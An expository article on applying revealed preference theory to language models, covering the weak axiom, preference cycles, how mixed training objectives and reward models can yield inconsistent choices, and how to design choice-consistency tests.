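# Testing whether an AI system's choices follow one consistent ordering

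## Choices that one ordering can and cannot explain

Economists and decision theorists use revealed preference theory to infer rankings from choices. They take a record of what someone picked and what else was available, and ask whether a single ranking of the options, from best to worst, could have produced every pick. If so, the ranking summarises the record and predicts further choices; otherwise, the record needs some other explanation. Economists developed the theory to study consumers' purchases, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the text-producing systems behind AI assistants. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that the method suits these models because a tester needs only their answers to made-up choice problems. No one has to supply correct answers or human judgements, and problems and responses are easy to generate in large numbers.

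### Options, menus and orderings

An option is anything a chooser could pick, such as a dessert, a basket of groceries, or a draft reply to a user. A menu is the set of options on offer in one choice, so {a,b} is the menu containing only a and b. A choice function C gives one pick for every menu. C({a,b}) = a means the chooser picks a when b is the only alternative.

An ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options x and y, x ranks at least as high as y or y ranks at least as high as x. Transitivity means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. Choices are rationalisable if a single ordering explains them all, meaning that the chooser takes the highest-ranked option in every menu, and non-rationalisable otherwise.

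A utility function u assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. For a finite set of options, every ordering can be represented by a utility function, and every utility function gives an ordering. Dean's (2015) lecture notes for doctoral students, *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, list this result among the basic theorems of the subject. One way to turn an ordering into a utility function is to let each option's number be the count of options that rank no higher than it does, including itself. With three options ranked a, b, c from highest to lowest, u(a) = 3, u(b) = 2 and u(c) = 1. Transitivity guarantees that the counts never contradict the ranking, since whatever ranks no higher than y also ranks no higher than anything above y. Conversely, ranking options by their numbers always gives an ordering, because any two numbers are comparable and "at least as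 large as" is transitive.

The numbers show only the ranking. Utilities of 100, 7 and 0 for a, b and c describe the same ordering as 3, 2 and 1, and the second set does not mean that a is three times as good as c. A chooser who takes a over b, b over c and c over a has no utility function, because u(a) would have to be larger than itself. A consistent ordering of infinitely many options can also lack one, but a set of draft replies is finite.

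### The weak axiom

Testing every possible ordering against a record of choices soon becomes impractical, because ten options have more than three million orderings. The weak axiom of revealed preference replaces that search with a check on pairs of choices. It requires that a chooser that picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. *Categorize Then Choose* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) writes C(S) for the option chosen from a set S and states the axiom this way: if x = C(S), y is another option in S, and x is in T, then y ≠ C(T).

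Any chooser who follows an ordering without ties satisfies the axiom, since an option below x cannot be the best in a menu that contains x. The converse also holds when the record covers every menu. Let x rank above y whenever the chooser picks x from {x,y}. Suppose x ranks above y and y ranks above z. By the axiom, the chooser cannot pick y from {x,y,z}, having picked x over y, and cannot pick z, having picked y over z. The chooser therefore picks x from {x,y,z}, and by the axiom cannot pick z from {x,z}, so the ranking is transitive. The axiom also implies that the option picked from any larger menu is picked over each of the others in pairs, so it is the highest-ranked option in that menu.

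The proof depends on menus of three options. Dean gives an example without them, in which the record contains only the choices of a from {a,b}, b from {b,c} and c from {a,c}. Any two of these menus share only one option, so no two choices can contradict each other, and the record passes the weak axiom even though no ordering explains it.

The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed to define preference through choice and to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). Samuelson worked on consumer demand, where prices and income determine what a buyer can afford. Hendrik Houthakker introduced the strong axiom in 1950. According to *Transitivity of preferences*, a paper on demand theory, it adds to the weak axiom only the requirement that revealed preference be transitive, which rules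 out cycles of any length. Kenneth Arrow (1959) extended the theory from consumer budgets to abstract menus, where the weak axiom is sufficient if the record covers every menu. Amartya Sen (1971) then split the axiom into two properties. Property alpha requires that an option picked from a large menu also be picked from any smaller menu that contains it. Property beta concerns menus from which a chooser accepts several options as equally good, so it adds nothing when each menu yields a single pick. For choices under a budget, economists now mostly use a related condition called the generalised axiom.

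### Four answers that no ordering explains

Suppose an assistant has to pick one of three draft replies, a, b and c, to send to a user. A tester offers it every menu with at least two replies, and it picks

- a from {a,b}
- b from {b,c}
- c from {a,c}
- c from {a,b,c}.

When offered pairs, the assistant picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, which is a preference cycle. Its choices also show menu dependence, meaning that the choice between two options changes when a third is added or removed. It picks b when offered only b and c, but picks c when offered all three. This directly violates the weak axiom, because the assistant picks b once when c is available and c once when b is available.

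Three options have six orderings without ties, few enough to check by hand.

| Ordering, best first | Pick from {a,b} | Pick from {b,c} | Pick from {a,c} | Pick from {a,b,c} | Answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The assistant's answers* | a | b | c | c | |
| a, b, c | a | b | a | a | 2 |
| a, c, b | a | c | a | a | 1 |
| b, a, c | b | b | a | b | 1 |
| b, c, a | b | b | c | b | 2 |
| c, a, b | a | c | c | c | 3 |
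| c, b, a | b | c | c | c | 2 |

None matches all four answers. The ordering c, a, b comes closest and misses only the pick from {b,c}.

If the pairwise choices form a cycle, any choice from the full menu conflicts with one of them. Picking a conflicts with c's win in {a,c}, picking b with a's win in {a,b}, and picking c with b's win in {b,c}. Manzini and Mariotti therefore define menu dependence more narrowly, as failing to pick from a larger menu an option that beats each of the others in pairs. No reply here beats both others, so by their definition the assistant's choices show a cycle but not menu dependence. With this definition, they prove that every violation of the weak axiom involves a pairwise cycle, menu dependence or both, provided the record covers all pairs and triples.

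A tester who asks only about pairs would miss many of the choices that no ordering can explain. Three options form three pairs and one triple, which allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 different records. Six follow an ordering, six contain a cycle, and the other twelve have pairwise choices that fit an ordering but a pick from the triple that does not. With four options, Manzini and Mariotti count 64 patterns of pairwise choices and more than 20,000 patterns across all menus. They also had people choose from every menu that can be formed from four schedules of money payments. A majority broke the weak axiom, and menu effects accounted for more of the failures than cycles did. The balance could well differ for an AI system choosing between replies.

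Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, point out that when a record is non-rationalisable, the outcome depends on the procedure. Suppose a developer looks for the assistant's best reply among a, b and c by comparing two of them and then comparing the winner with the third. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, then starting with a and b selects c, starting with b and c selects a, and starting with a and c selects b. The developer therefore determines the winner by choosing which pair to compare first.

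Some breaches of the weak axiom are sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there is also an orange. Another guest stays for tea when the alternative is to go home, but goes home when the host offers tea or cocaine. In both cases the menu changes how the guest sees an option, because taking the last apple is rude and offering cocaine reveals something about the host. Describing the options more finely, with "the last apple" and "an apple" as different things, restores the ordering. But a tester who may redescribe options at will can explain away any contradiction, so the tester has to settle the descriptions before the choices come in.

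### Ties, changes of mind and varying answers

A chooser with a consistent ordering can still make choices that look contradictory, most simply because it is indifferent between some options. Dean gives the example of a buyer who does not care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle. Taking red one day and blue the next hardly makes the buyer irrational. Similarly, if the assistant ranks all three replies equal, it chose a best option all four times. Dean notes that total indifference explains any possible record, which is why tests on single choices usually assume that there are no ties.

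A tester can check whether a tie between two replies, a and b, reflects indifference by slightly improving a. If the improved version beats a, transitivity requires it to beat b as well. An assistant that still picks b over the improved reply was not indifferent in the sense that an ordering allows. Very small differences complicate this check. In an old example, a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, starting with one that has no sugar, and each cup has one more grain of sugar than the cup before. A drinker who likes coffee unsweetened cannot tell neighbouring cups apart and calls each pair equal, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. No ordering allows a series of ties to add up to a strict preference, so the improvement to a has to be large enough to notice.

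The weak axiom compares choices made at different times and assumes that the ranking did not change in between. If the assistant ranked the replies a, b, c while it answered the first two questions and c, a, b while it answered the last two, then every answer followed an ordering, but the ordering changed. A given version of a language model does not change between conversations unless its developer updates it or the product stores a memory of earlier sessions, so asking each question in a fresh conversation removes most opportunities for the ranking to change. Within one conversation, earlier answers are part of the input to later ones and may well influence them. Andrews recommends instructing the model to take a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and testing consistency within that role, because it is unclear that answers given in two different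 roles should agree.

The same question can also get different answers on different runs. A language model produces text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software around it usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A single answer is therefore one sample, and a test should record the choice probability p(x,y), the share of repeated trials in which the chooser picks x over y. If the assistant takes a over b in 70 of 100 runs, then p(a,b) = 0.7 and p(b,a) = 0.3.

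Random variation alone can produce cycles. Suppose an assistant's majority answers follow the ordering a, b, c, with p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) all equal to 0.7, and we ask it about each pair once. If the runs are independent, it chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, as in the running example, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. It produces the opposite cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. About one test in five would therefore report a cycle that would disappear with more runs. If p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) are all equal to 0.9, however, the majority answers form a cycle, and more runs would confirm it. Conditions known as stochastic transitivity formalize the distinction between cycles due to random variation and cycles in the majority answers.

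When choices vary, Dean would model their distribution directly and finds it unsatisfactory to count every option that is ever chosen as tied for best. Counting that way would treat a reply chosen in 99 runs out of 100 as equal to one chosen in a single run. In the running example, each of the four answers is meant to be the one the assistant gives every time that menu comes up.

### What "preference" refers to

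A language model "prefers" a to b if it picks a from {a,b}, or picks a more often than not. The term describes the model's choices and does not imply that the model wants, feels or experiences anything.

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether this usage suits people. Samuelson's proposal to do without mental states was influential, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most economists did not follow him all the way, and many now treat preferences as mental evaluations that help to cause choices. Rubinstein and Salant side with the mental reading where human welfare is at stake. They imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and always takes the top one. An observer would infer a preference for candidate A, but the chooser only prefers whichever file is on top. They also imagine a person who consistently minimises his own happiness.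 His choices are perfectly rationalisable, but the ordering behind them is the reverse of what is good for him. For a robot that takes in a menu and puts out a pick, however, they write that rationalisability would have no mental meaning and would describe only a property of its procedure. The tests apply to language models in this procedural sense. The example of the files is still relevant, because an ordering fitted to the wrong description of the options is not useful. Andrews also stresses that a model can satisfy every consistency axiom while its choices serve a terrible objective.

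### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these in stages. In pretraining, the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text in passages from an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text in the style of almost any kind of author, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good replies, and then on feedback. In the best-known version of feedback training, people mark the better of two replies to the same request. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives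 any reply a score that estimates how much people would like it. The language model then writes many replies, and the algorithm shifts its parameters to make high-scoring ones more probable. Scores can also come from another AI system that grades replies against written principles, or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. All these stages adjust the same parameters.

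## How training on several objectives can break a single ordering

The stages of training pull a language model's parameters in different directions. Pretraining uses text by people who disagree with one another. The raters who compare replies may apply different standards, and a developer may collect some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model therefore has mixed objectives, meaning that several goals, graders or bodies of opinion shape it. Even if each of them ranks the options consistently, their combination may not, and the outcome depends on the rule that combines them.

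### Sums with fixed weights

Suppose one grader scores draft replies for helpfulness, another scores them for safety, and the developer adds the scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each reply then has one total, and the totals give a single ordering. This holds even if the graders disagree about every reply and the weights are arbitrary. Other formulas also produce a single ordering, as long as each reply's number depends only on that reply and not on the other replies available.

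*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes self-driving cars whose planning software scores each possible path by a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency, then takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and according to Wang no one claims that the weights represent a defensible ethical judgement about risk. Fixed weights make the car's choices consistent, but they don't ensure that those choices are good.

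A developer who does not want to set weights can compare options by Pareto dominance, which ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Pareto dominance never produces a cycle, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Wang gives the example of a study of liver transplants in the United States, in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, identified those that did worse than some alternative on every objective, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. A language model that has to answer must make that choice itself. If it settles each unranked pair by an independent coin toss, three mutually unranked replies form a cycle a quarter of the time.

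### Majorities among consistent rankings

Now suppose three groups of equal size each have a consistent ordering of the replies a, b and c, and the majority decides each pair.

| Group | Ordering, best first | Pick from {a,b} | Pick from {b,c} | Pick from {a,c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | a | b | a |
| 2 | b, c, a | b | b | c |
| 3 | c, a, b | a | c | c |
| *Majority* | *none* | a | b | c |

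Two of the three groups prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority's choices form the same cycle as the assistant's pairwise answers in the running example, although everyone in each group has a consistent ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) models a language model's choices as a mixture of such orderings and traces the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox, and Kenneth May extended it in 1954 to choices that vary at random.

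Pretraining could carry this pattern into a language model. To predict people's answers to "a or b?" well, the model has to match how often they give each answer. If the three groups wrote equal shares of the text, the best predictions are p(a,b) = p(b,c) = p(c,a) = 2/3, and repeating the questions would only confirm the cycle. A tester who asks each question once, in separate conversations, would see a cycle in one test out of three. If the model instead kept to one group's ordering throughout a conversation, no single conversation would contain a cycle, but across many conversations the model would still choose a over b, b over c, and c over a two thirds of the time.

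A majority cycle needs at least three different orderings. With only two groups, each with its own ordering, the larger group wins every comparison on which they disagree, so the majority result matches that group's ordering. A single helpfulness ranking and a single harmlessness ranking, each applied without error, therefore cannot produce a majority cycle.

Cycles are hard to avoid when many raters compare many replies. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if those preferences contain no majority cycle. Under assumptions that the paper calls mild, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of replies grows. Ten replies contain 120 sets of three and a hundred contain 161,700. A cycle in any one set is enough, so a cycle can be likely even when most comparisons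 are consistent with each other.

### Thresholds

A single rater with two criteria can also produce a cycle. Suppose the rater takes the less harmful of two replies if their harm scores differ by more than 2, and otherwise takes the more helpful one. Reply A has harm 1 and helpfulness 1, B has harm 3 and helpfulness 2, and C has harm 5 and helpfulness 3. The rater then picks B over A, C over B, and A over C.

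- A and B differ in harm by 2, so the rater takes B, the more helpful reply.
- B and C also differ by 2, so the rater takes C.
- A and C differ by 4, so the rater takes A, the less harmful reply.

B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. As with the cups of coffee, two small differences that the rater ignores add up to a large one. Nothing here is random, so every repetition gives the same cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this kind in 1969.

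A weighted sum of the same scores always gives a single ordering. If a reply's total is its helpfulness minus w times its harm, then A gets 1 − w, B gets 2 − 3w and C gets 3 − 5w. The ordering is C, B, A when w is below one half and A, B, C when w is above one half, and all three tie when w is exactly one half. The threshold rule behaves like a sum whose weight on harm is low when the replies are similar and jumps when they are far apart. A threshold on each reply's level of harm, rather than on the difference between replies, also gives a single ordering. A rater who rejects any reply with harm above 4 and then takes the most helpful of the others ranks B first, A second and C last in every menu.

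Rating guidelines can easily contain a difference threshold, such as an instruction to prefer the more helpful reply unless it is much more harmful. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review of preference training, likewise traces cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

### How a reward model averages conflicting opinions

Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to turn raters' comparisons into a reward model. It gives each reply x to a prompt a score r(x) and sets the probability that a rater prefers x to y at

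p(x,y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

With a lead of one point, x wins 73 percent of the time, and with a lead of two points, 88 percent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the model cannot represent a cycle among replies to one prompt, because each reply has one score. If the raters' comparisons contain a cycle, the fitted scores must misrepresent some of them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters' comparisons depend on hidden context, the reward model's fitted scores put the replies in exactly the order of their Borda counts. Hidden context is anything that influences the raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which objective the rater was judging. Let p(x,y) be the share of comparisons that x wins against y across all hidden contexts, with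 p(x,x) = 1/2. The Borda count of x, named after a voting rule, is the average of p(x,y) over all replies y.

The proof uses the fact that, with the best-fitting scores, each reply's predicted probabilities of beating the other replies add up to the same total as its actual probabilities. Raising r(x) raises all the predicted probabilities for x, so a reply with a larger actual total must have a larger score. Sometimes no finite scores give the best fit, but a small penalty on large scores fixes this without changing the order.

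The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and scores that can be set freely. Real reward models have limited data and use one network for all prompts, so they can only approximate the Borda order. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result in a simulation in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, and those above were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value. An option at 0.75 has a higher Borda count than one at 0.9, despite its lower average value.

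In the example of the three groups, each reply wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda count of one half. The reward model therefore gives them equal scores, which turns the cycle into a tie. The scores for a single prompt follow an ordering however contradictory the raters' preferences are.

That ordering can depend on which replies the raters saw. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank the replies a, b, c and 40 percent rank them b, c, a. The Borda counts are about 0.57 for a, 0.63 for b and 0.30 for c, so b gets the highest score even though a majority prefers a to both b and c. Without c in the data, a has 0.55 and b has 0.45, so their order reverses. Two reward models built from the same raters can therefore rank a and b differently only because one was also trained on comparisons with c. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*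 (2025) uses the theorem to make a related criticism, that standard feedback training can give the highest reward to an option that loses to another by majority.

Developers know that their data contain cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, lists three common sources: near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. The models' developers look for these inconsistent parts of the data, then fit a Bradley–Terry model as an approximation.

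### Why one score per reply does not make pairwise answers consistent

It might seem that a language model with a consistent reward model should itself choose consistently. But the reward model's ordering covers replies to one prompt, and a revealed preference test uses many prompts. When a tester asks "Which is better, a or b?", the two drafts are part of the prompt, and the replies under evaluation are the short answers "a" and "b". The question about b and c is another prompt, and so is the question about a and c. The three questions involve six scores:

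| Prompt | Score of the first answer | Score of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| a or b? | "a": 0.7 | "b": 0 |
| b or c? | "b": 0.7 | "c": 0 |
| c or a? | "c": 0.7 | "a": 0 |

A language model that gives the highest-scoring answer to every prompt can pick a over b, b over c and c over a. The scores do not conflict, because the answer "a" has a separate score in each prompt where it appears, and nothing in the training objective links the two scores.

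Scores for different prompts are not on a common scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) illustrates this with the decision to keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, keeping the engine has a reward of 1 and replacing it has a reward of −0.5. At high mileage, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.5. A standard method of recovering rewards from a trained model returns 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The method recovers the correct gap between the two actions, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But both rewards are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, and no number of comparisons within a situation would correct these errors.

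If the three groups rate answers to the three pairwise questions, two thirds of them mark "a" as better than "b" in the first question, and the Bradley–Terry model gives "a" a lead of about 0.69 points. "b" gets the same lead in the second question and "c" in the third. Feedback training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal result multiplies the earlier model's odds of an answer by e raised to the power of its lead divided by λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the earlier model, here the pretrained one, already gives each favoured answer two thirds of the time. Training then raises the odds from 2:1 to 8:1 and the choice probability from 0.67 to 0.89. These ratings therefore train a strong cycle into the pairwise answers, even though the same people's opinions cancelled out when they rated a, b and c as replies to one prompt.

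Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that a model which reads both replies together can represent cyclic preferences, whereas one that scores each reply separately cannot. An assistant answering a pairwise question reads both replies, so its architecture does not prevent cycles. It may still answer consistently, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. If training produces an internal estimate of a reply's quality and the model uses it in every comparison, the answers will follow an ordering. This consistency would be a by-product of how the model generalises, not a requirement of the training objective.

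### Whether mixed training causes the contradictions

The examples prove that mixed objectives can produce contradictory choices. To show that this happens in language models, someone would have to train one copy of a model on a known mixture of objectives, others on each objective alone, and another on a fixed-weight sum of the objectives, then compare their choices. A search found no such experiment, so the evidence for language models is indirect.

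Siththaranjan and colleagues did control the mixture, but only for reward models. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters compared two replies in a conversation. Half the comparisons concern which reply is more helpful and honest, and half concern which is more harmless. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which of two ordinary replies was more helpful.

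| Training comparisons | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixture produced a compromise between the two objectives. It also had an effect that the researchers could detect without knowing which half each comparison came from. They trained further models that give each reply a range of scores, and measured how much of the variation in scores the reply itself explains. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone, and 0.53 for both together. The standard reward models gave each reply one score, so they could not produce a cycle within a prompt. The experiment did not test an assistant's choices.

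Zhang and colleagues studied a general preference model, which can produce cycles because it gives each reply a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, and the score of x against y is x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. Three replies evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 then form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.70. A radius of about 0.9 lowers that probability to two thirds, as in the voting example. The researchers built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that grades replies separately on criteria such as honesty and instruction following. Their model learned these cycles almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. This shows that conflicting criteria can produce cycles that a suitable model will learn. But the researchers constructed the cycles deliberately, so the result does not show how often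 models would learn them from ordinary training data.

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimated a ranking from contradictory comparisons, generated new comparisons that agree with it, and trained language models on the resulting data. The models became more consistent without losing agreement with human preferences. This is evidence that contradictions in training data contribute to contradictions in models' choices. It does not show that mixed objectives cause the contradictions in the data, because careless or noisy labels would produce them too.

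Other findings suggest that mixed training is neither sufficient nor necessary to produce cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested open-weight models and frontier models from OpenAI on economic choices. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to a perfect 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and the OpenAI models. Cycles were rare even though all of these models learned from text by many authors. People may disagree less about economic choices than about moral or aesthetic ones, however, so the result may not extend to other kinds of choices. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models acquire several orderings from the many people who wrote and annotated their training data, but they do not test that explanation. They also find cycles in factual questions, such as which of two cities has more people, where a conflict of values is an unlikely cause.

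A model's consistency can also change while its training stays the same. Liu and colleagues asked models to compare the coherence of summaries and counted how many sets of five summaries produced no cycles. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the share of sets without cycles fell from 91 to 65 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 94.8 to 74 percent for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers suspect that the reasoning introduced different standards into different comparisons, which is how the threshold rule produces its cycle. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its consistency in budget choices. Mixed training may well give a model several standards, but the prompt then affects which one it applies. The order and wording of the options also affect its choices, so a tester has to rule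 them out before attributing a cycle to conflicting objectives.

Models trained with some newer methods would be good subjects for the missing experiment because those methods don't assume a single score. One of them, Nash learning, treats training as a game between two models, where a model wins when raters prefer its reply, and looks for a model that no rival beats on average. With the three groups, that model gives a, b and c a third of the time each, because every reply then wins exactly half its comparisons against that mix. Rawat reported in March 2026 that no study had run revealed preference tests on models trained with such relaxed objectives.

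## Collecting choices from an AI system

Before testing whether a language model's choices fit an ordering, an experimenter decides which options and menus to use, how to word the questions, and which answers to count. Each decision can create a contradiction unrelated to mixed objectives, or hide a real one.

### Options and menus

Small influences can decide a choice between nearly equal options, so near ties easily produce contradictions. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four sets of 50 items: US cities, radioactive isotopes, jokes, and people in the Moral Machine dilemmas, where a runaway car must hit one of two people. In the first set, the models judged which of two cities has more people. The researchers sorted the cities by population and skipped any within 3,000 residents of the last one selected, because census estimates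 are too imprecise to rank cities that close. Jokes have no official score, so the researchers could not remove near ties from that set in the same way.

With fifty items, a tester can cover all 1,225 pairs. But the same items form 19,600 menus of three and more than a quadrillion menus overall, which is why many experiments use only pairs. Pairs alone cannot reveal menu dependence, however often the tester repeats them. An assistant whose pairwise answers rank a first, b second and c third might still pick b or c when offered all three.

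With fewer options, a tester can include larger menus. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose among 18 Apple Watches. The experiment uses 8,807 menus, made up of all 153 pairs, all 816 triples and 3 percent of the menus of each larger size. Each model chooses from every menu 2,000 times, with the watches in a new random order each time, for a total of more than 17 million choices per model.

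*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models get worse at comparing options as the list grows, and that they tend to pick options near the start. A model that picks a from {a, b} but b from a list of 200 that includes both may simply have failed to compare them.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Most experiments instruct the model to name exactly one option, even if it would otherwise decline or call the options equal. Chawla and colleagues report that in difficult ethical comparisons, models often refuse to choose or say they are picking at random. They discarded every output that did not name one of the two options. Their statistical model also allows for some of the remaining answers being random, which moves a choice probability towards one half without changing which option is more likely to be chosen.

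Discarding refusals is safe only if they are unrelated to the choice. Suppose an assistant ranks three replies in the order a, b, c and would pick a over c in 60 of 100 runs. If something about this pair turns half of those 60 runs into refusals, the tester counts 30 picks of a and 40 of c. The recorded p(a,c) is 0.43, so c appears to beat a. Because a beats b and b beats c, the recorded choices form a cycle. Reporting the share of discarded answers for each pair would expose the problem.

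A tester could instead offer "neither" as an answer. This shows where the model has no ranking, but the extra option may affect the choice between the other two. The results also need careful interpretation. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation of a software package, describes tests in which GPT-4o-mini moderated online content. In some severe cases, the model refused every mild action on the menu. The software counted this as inconsistency, but the documentation recommends treating it as a fixed limit on what the model will do.

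### Sampled answers, first-token probabilities and reasoning

A language model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, or token, from a score called a logit. If the tester asks for a single letter, the odds between the answers A and B are

P(A) / P(B) = e^((u_A − u_B)/τ),

where u_A and u_B are their logits and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 0.4 gives A a 60 percent share of the answers. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 10 produce the same record.

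A tester who can read the logits gets the exact choice probability from one run. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster did this for open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide these probabilities for their models in the study, so Buchanan and Foster asked those models each question 20 to 50 times. Samples of this size leave some doubt about close pairs. For example, an option with a choice probability of 0.6 fails to win a majority of 25 runs about 15 percent of the time.

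First-token probabilities can also miss part of the answer. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its first-token probability on tokens other than the option letters. These tokens are not necessarily refusals, because some models begin with formatting characters. The method fails when a model reasons before it answers, because the first token is then part of the reasoning.

Reasoning changes the choices. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning often made comparisons less transitive, although Gemma 2 9B scored 89.9 percent with and without it when ranking documents by relevance. Buchanan and Foster had four open-weight models write an explanation before choosing and measured, in logits, how much the models favoured the first-listed option. For Llama 3.1 8B, this advantage rose from 0.17 to 2.63, enough to raise the first option's share from 54 to 93 percent when two options are equally good.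 It also rose for two other models, while Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. A tester should therefore use the same reasoning mode that the assistant will use in practice.

### How listing order creates or hides a cycle

Suppose that an assistant ranks three replies in the order c, b, a, and that listing a reply first raises its share of the choices by 0.2 and listing it second lowers it by the same amount. The tester always lists the replies alphabetically. The invented numbers below show how often the assistant picks the alphabetically earlier reply.

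| Pair | Share when listed first | Share when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| b against c | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| a against c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If the options are always listed alphabetically, the tester sees only the first column of shares. The assistant picks a over b and b over c in 60 percent of runs, and c over a in 55 percent. These majority choices form a cycle, and more runs would confirm it. Averaging the shares across both listing orders recovers the ranking c, b, a.

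Always listing options alphabetically can hide a real cycle. Suppose a system chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a with probability 0.6 each, averaged over both listing orders, and that being listed first raises an option's probability by 0.2. Alphabetical listing then raises the first two probabilities to 0.8 and lowers the third to 0.4, so the answers appear to follow the ordering a, b, c.

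Averaging over the two listing orders works best on the logit scale. If x leads y by v on its merits, and being listed first adds α, then x leads by v + α when listed first and by v − α when listed second, which averages to v. Averaging sampled choices also puts the better option ahead, but a strong position effect can make its lead too small to detect. With v = 0.4 and α = 5, the system picks x in 99.5 percent of runs when x is first and 1 percent when x is second. The average is 50.3 percent, which can't be distinguished from a tie in a sample of ordinary size.

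Position effects don't always favour the first option. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models acted as shopping agents and chose among three products. Being listed first lowered a product's chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points, though the smallest effect, for Claude Sonnet 4, was not statistically significant. A tester therefore has to vary the order of the options rather than assume which position a system favours.

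### A worked design

Chawla and colleagues controlled for order, labels and wording as follows:

1. For each of the 1,225 pairs, they drew two different letters at random and used them as labels, in case a model favours particular letters.
2. They wrote four versions of the instructions, using two wordings of the question, each with and without a role. For jokes, the role was a professional comedian.
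3. They presented each version in both orders, which gives eight conditions per pair and 9,800 prompts in total.
4. They ran every prompt the same number of times, extracted the chosen label after any reasoning, and discarded unreadable answers. Ten runs per prompt would give 98,000 answers for one model and one set of items.
5. They tested the answers within each of the eight conditions as well as in the pooled record.

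Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investments and scored how evenly they split their choices between the two labels, from 0 for always picking the same label to 1 for an even split. Ministral 3 8B scored 0.09 with the original prompt and 0.72 with a shorter version containing the same information. If three prompts each produce a different ordering, pooling their answers can create a majority cycle, just as pooling three groups of voters can, and in other cases pooling can make inconsistent choices look consistent.

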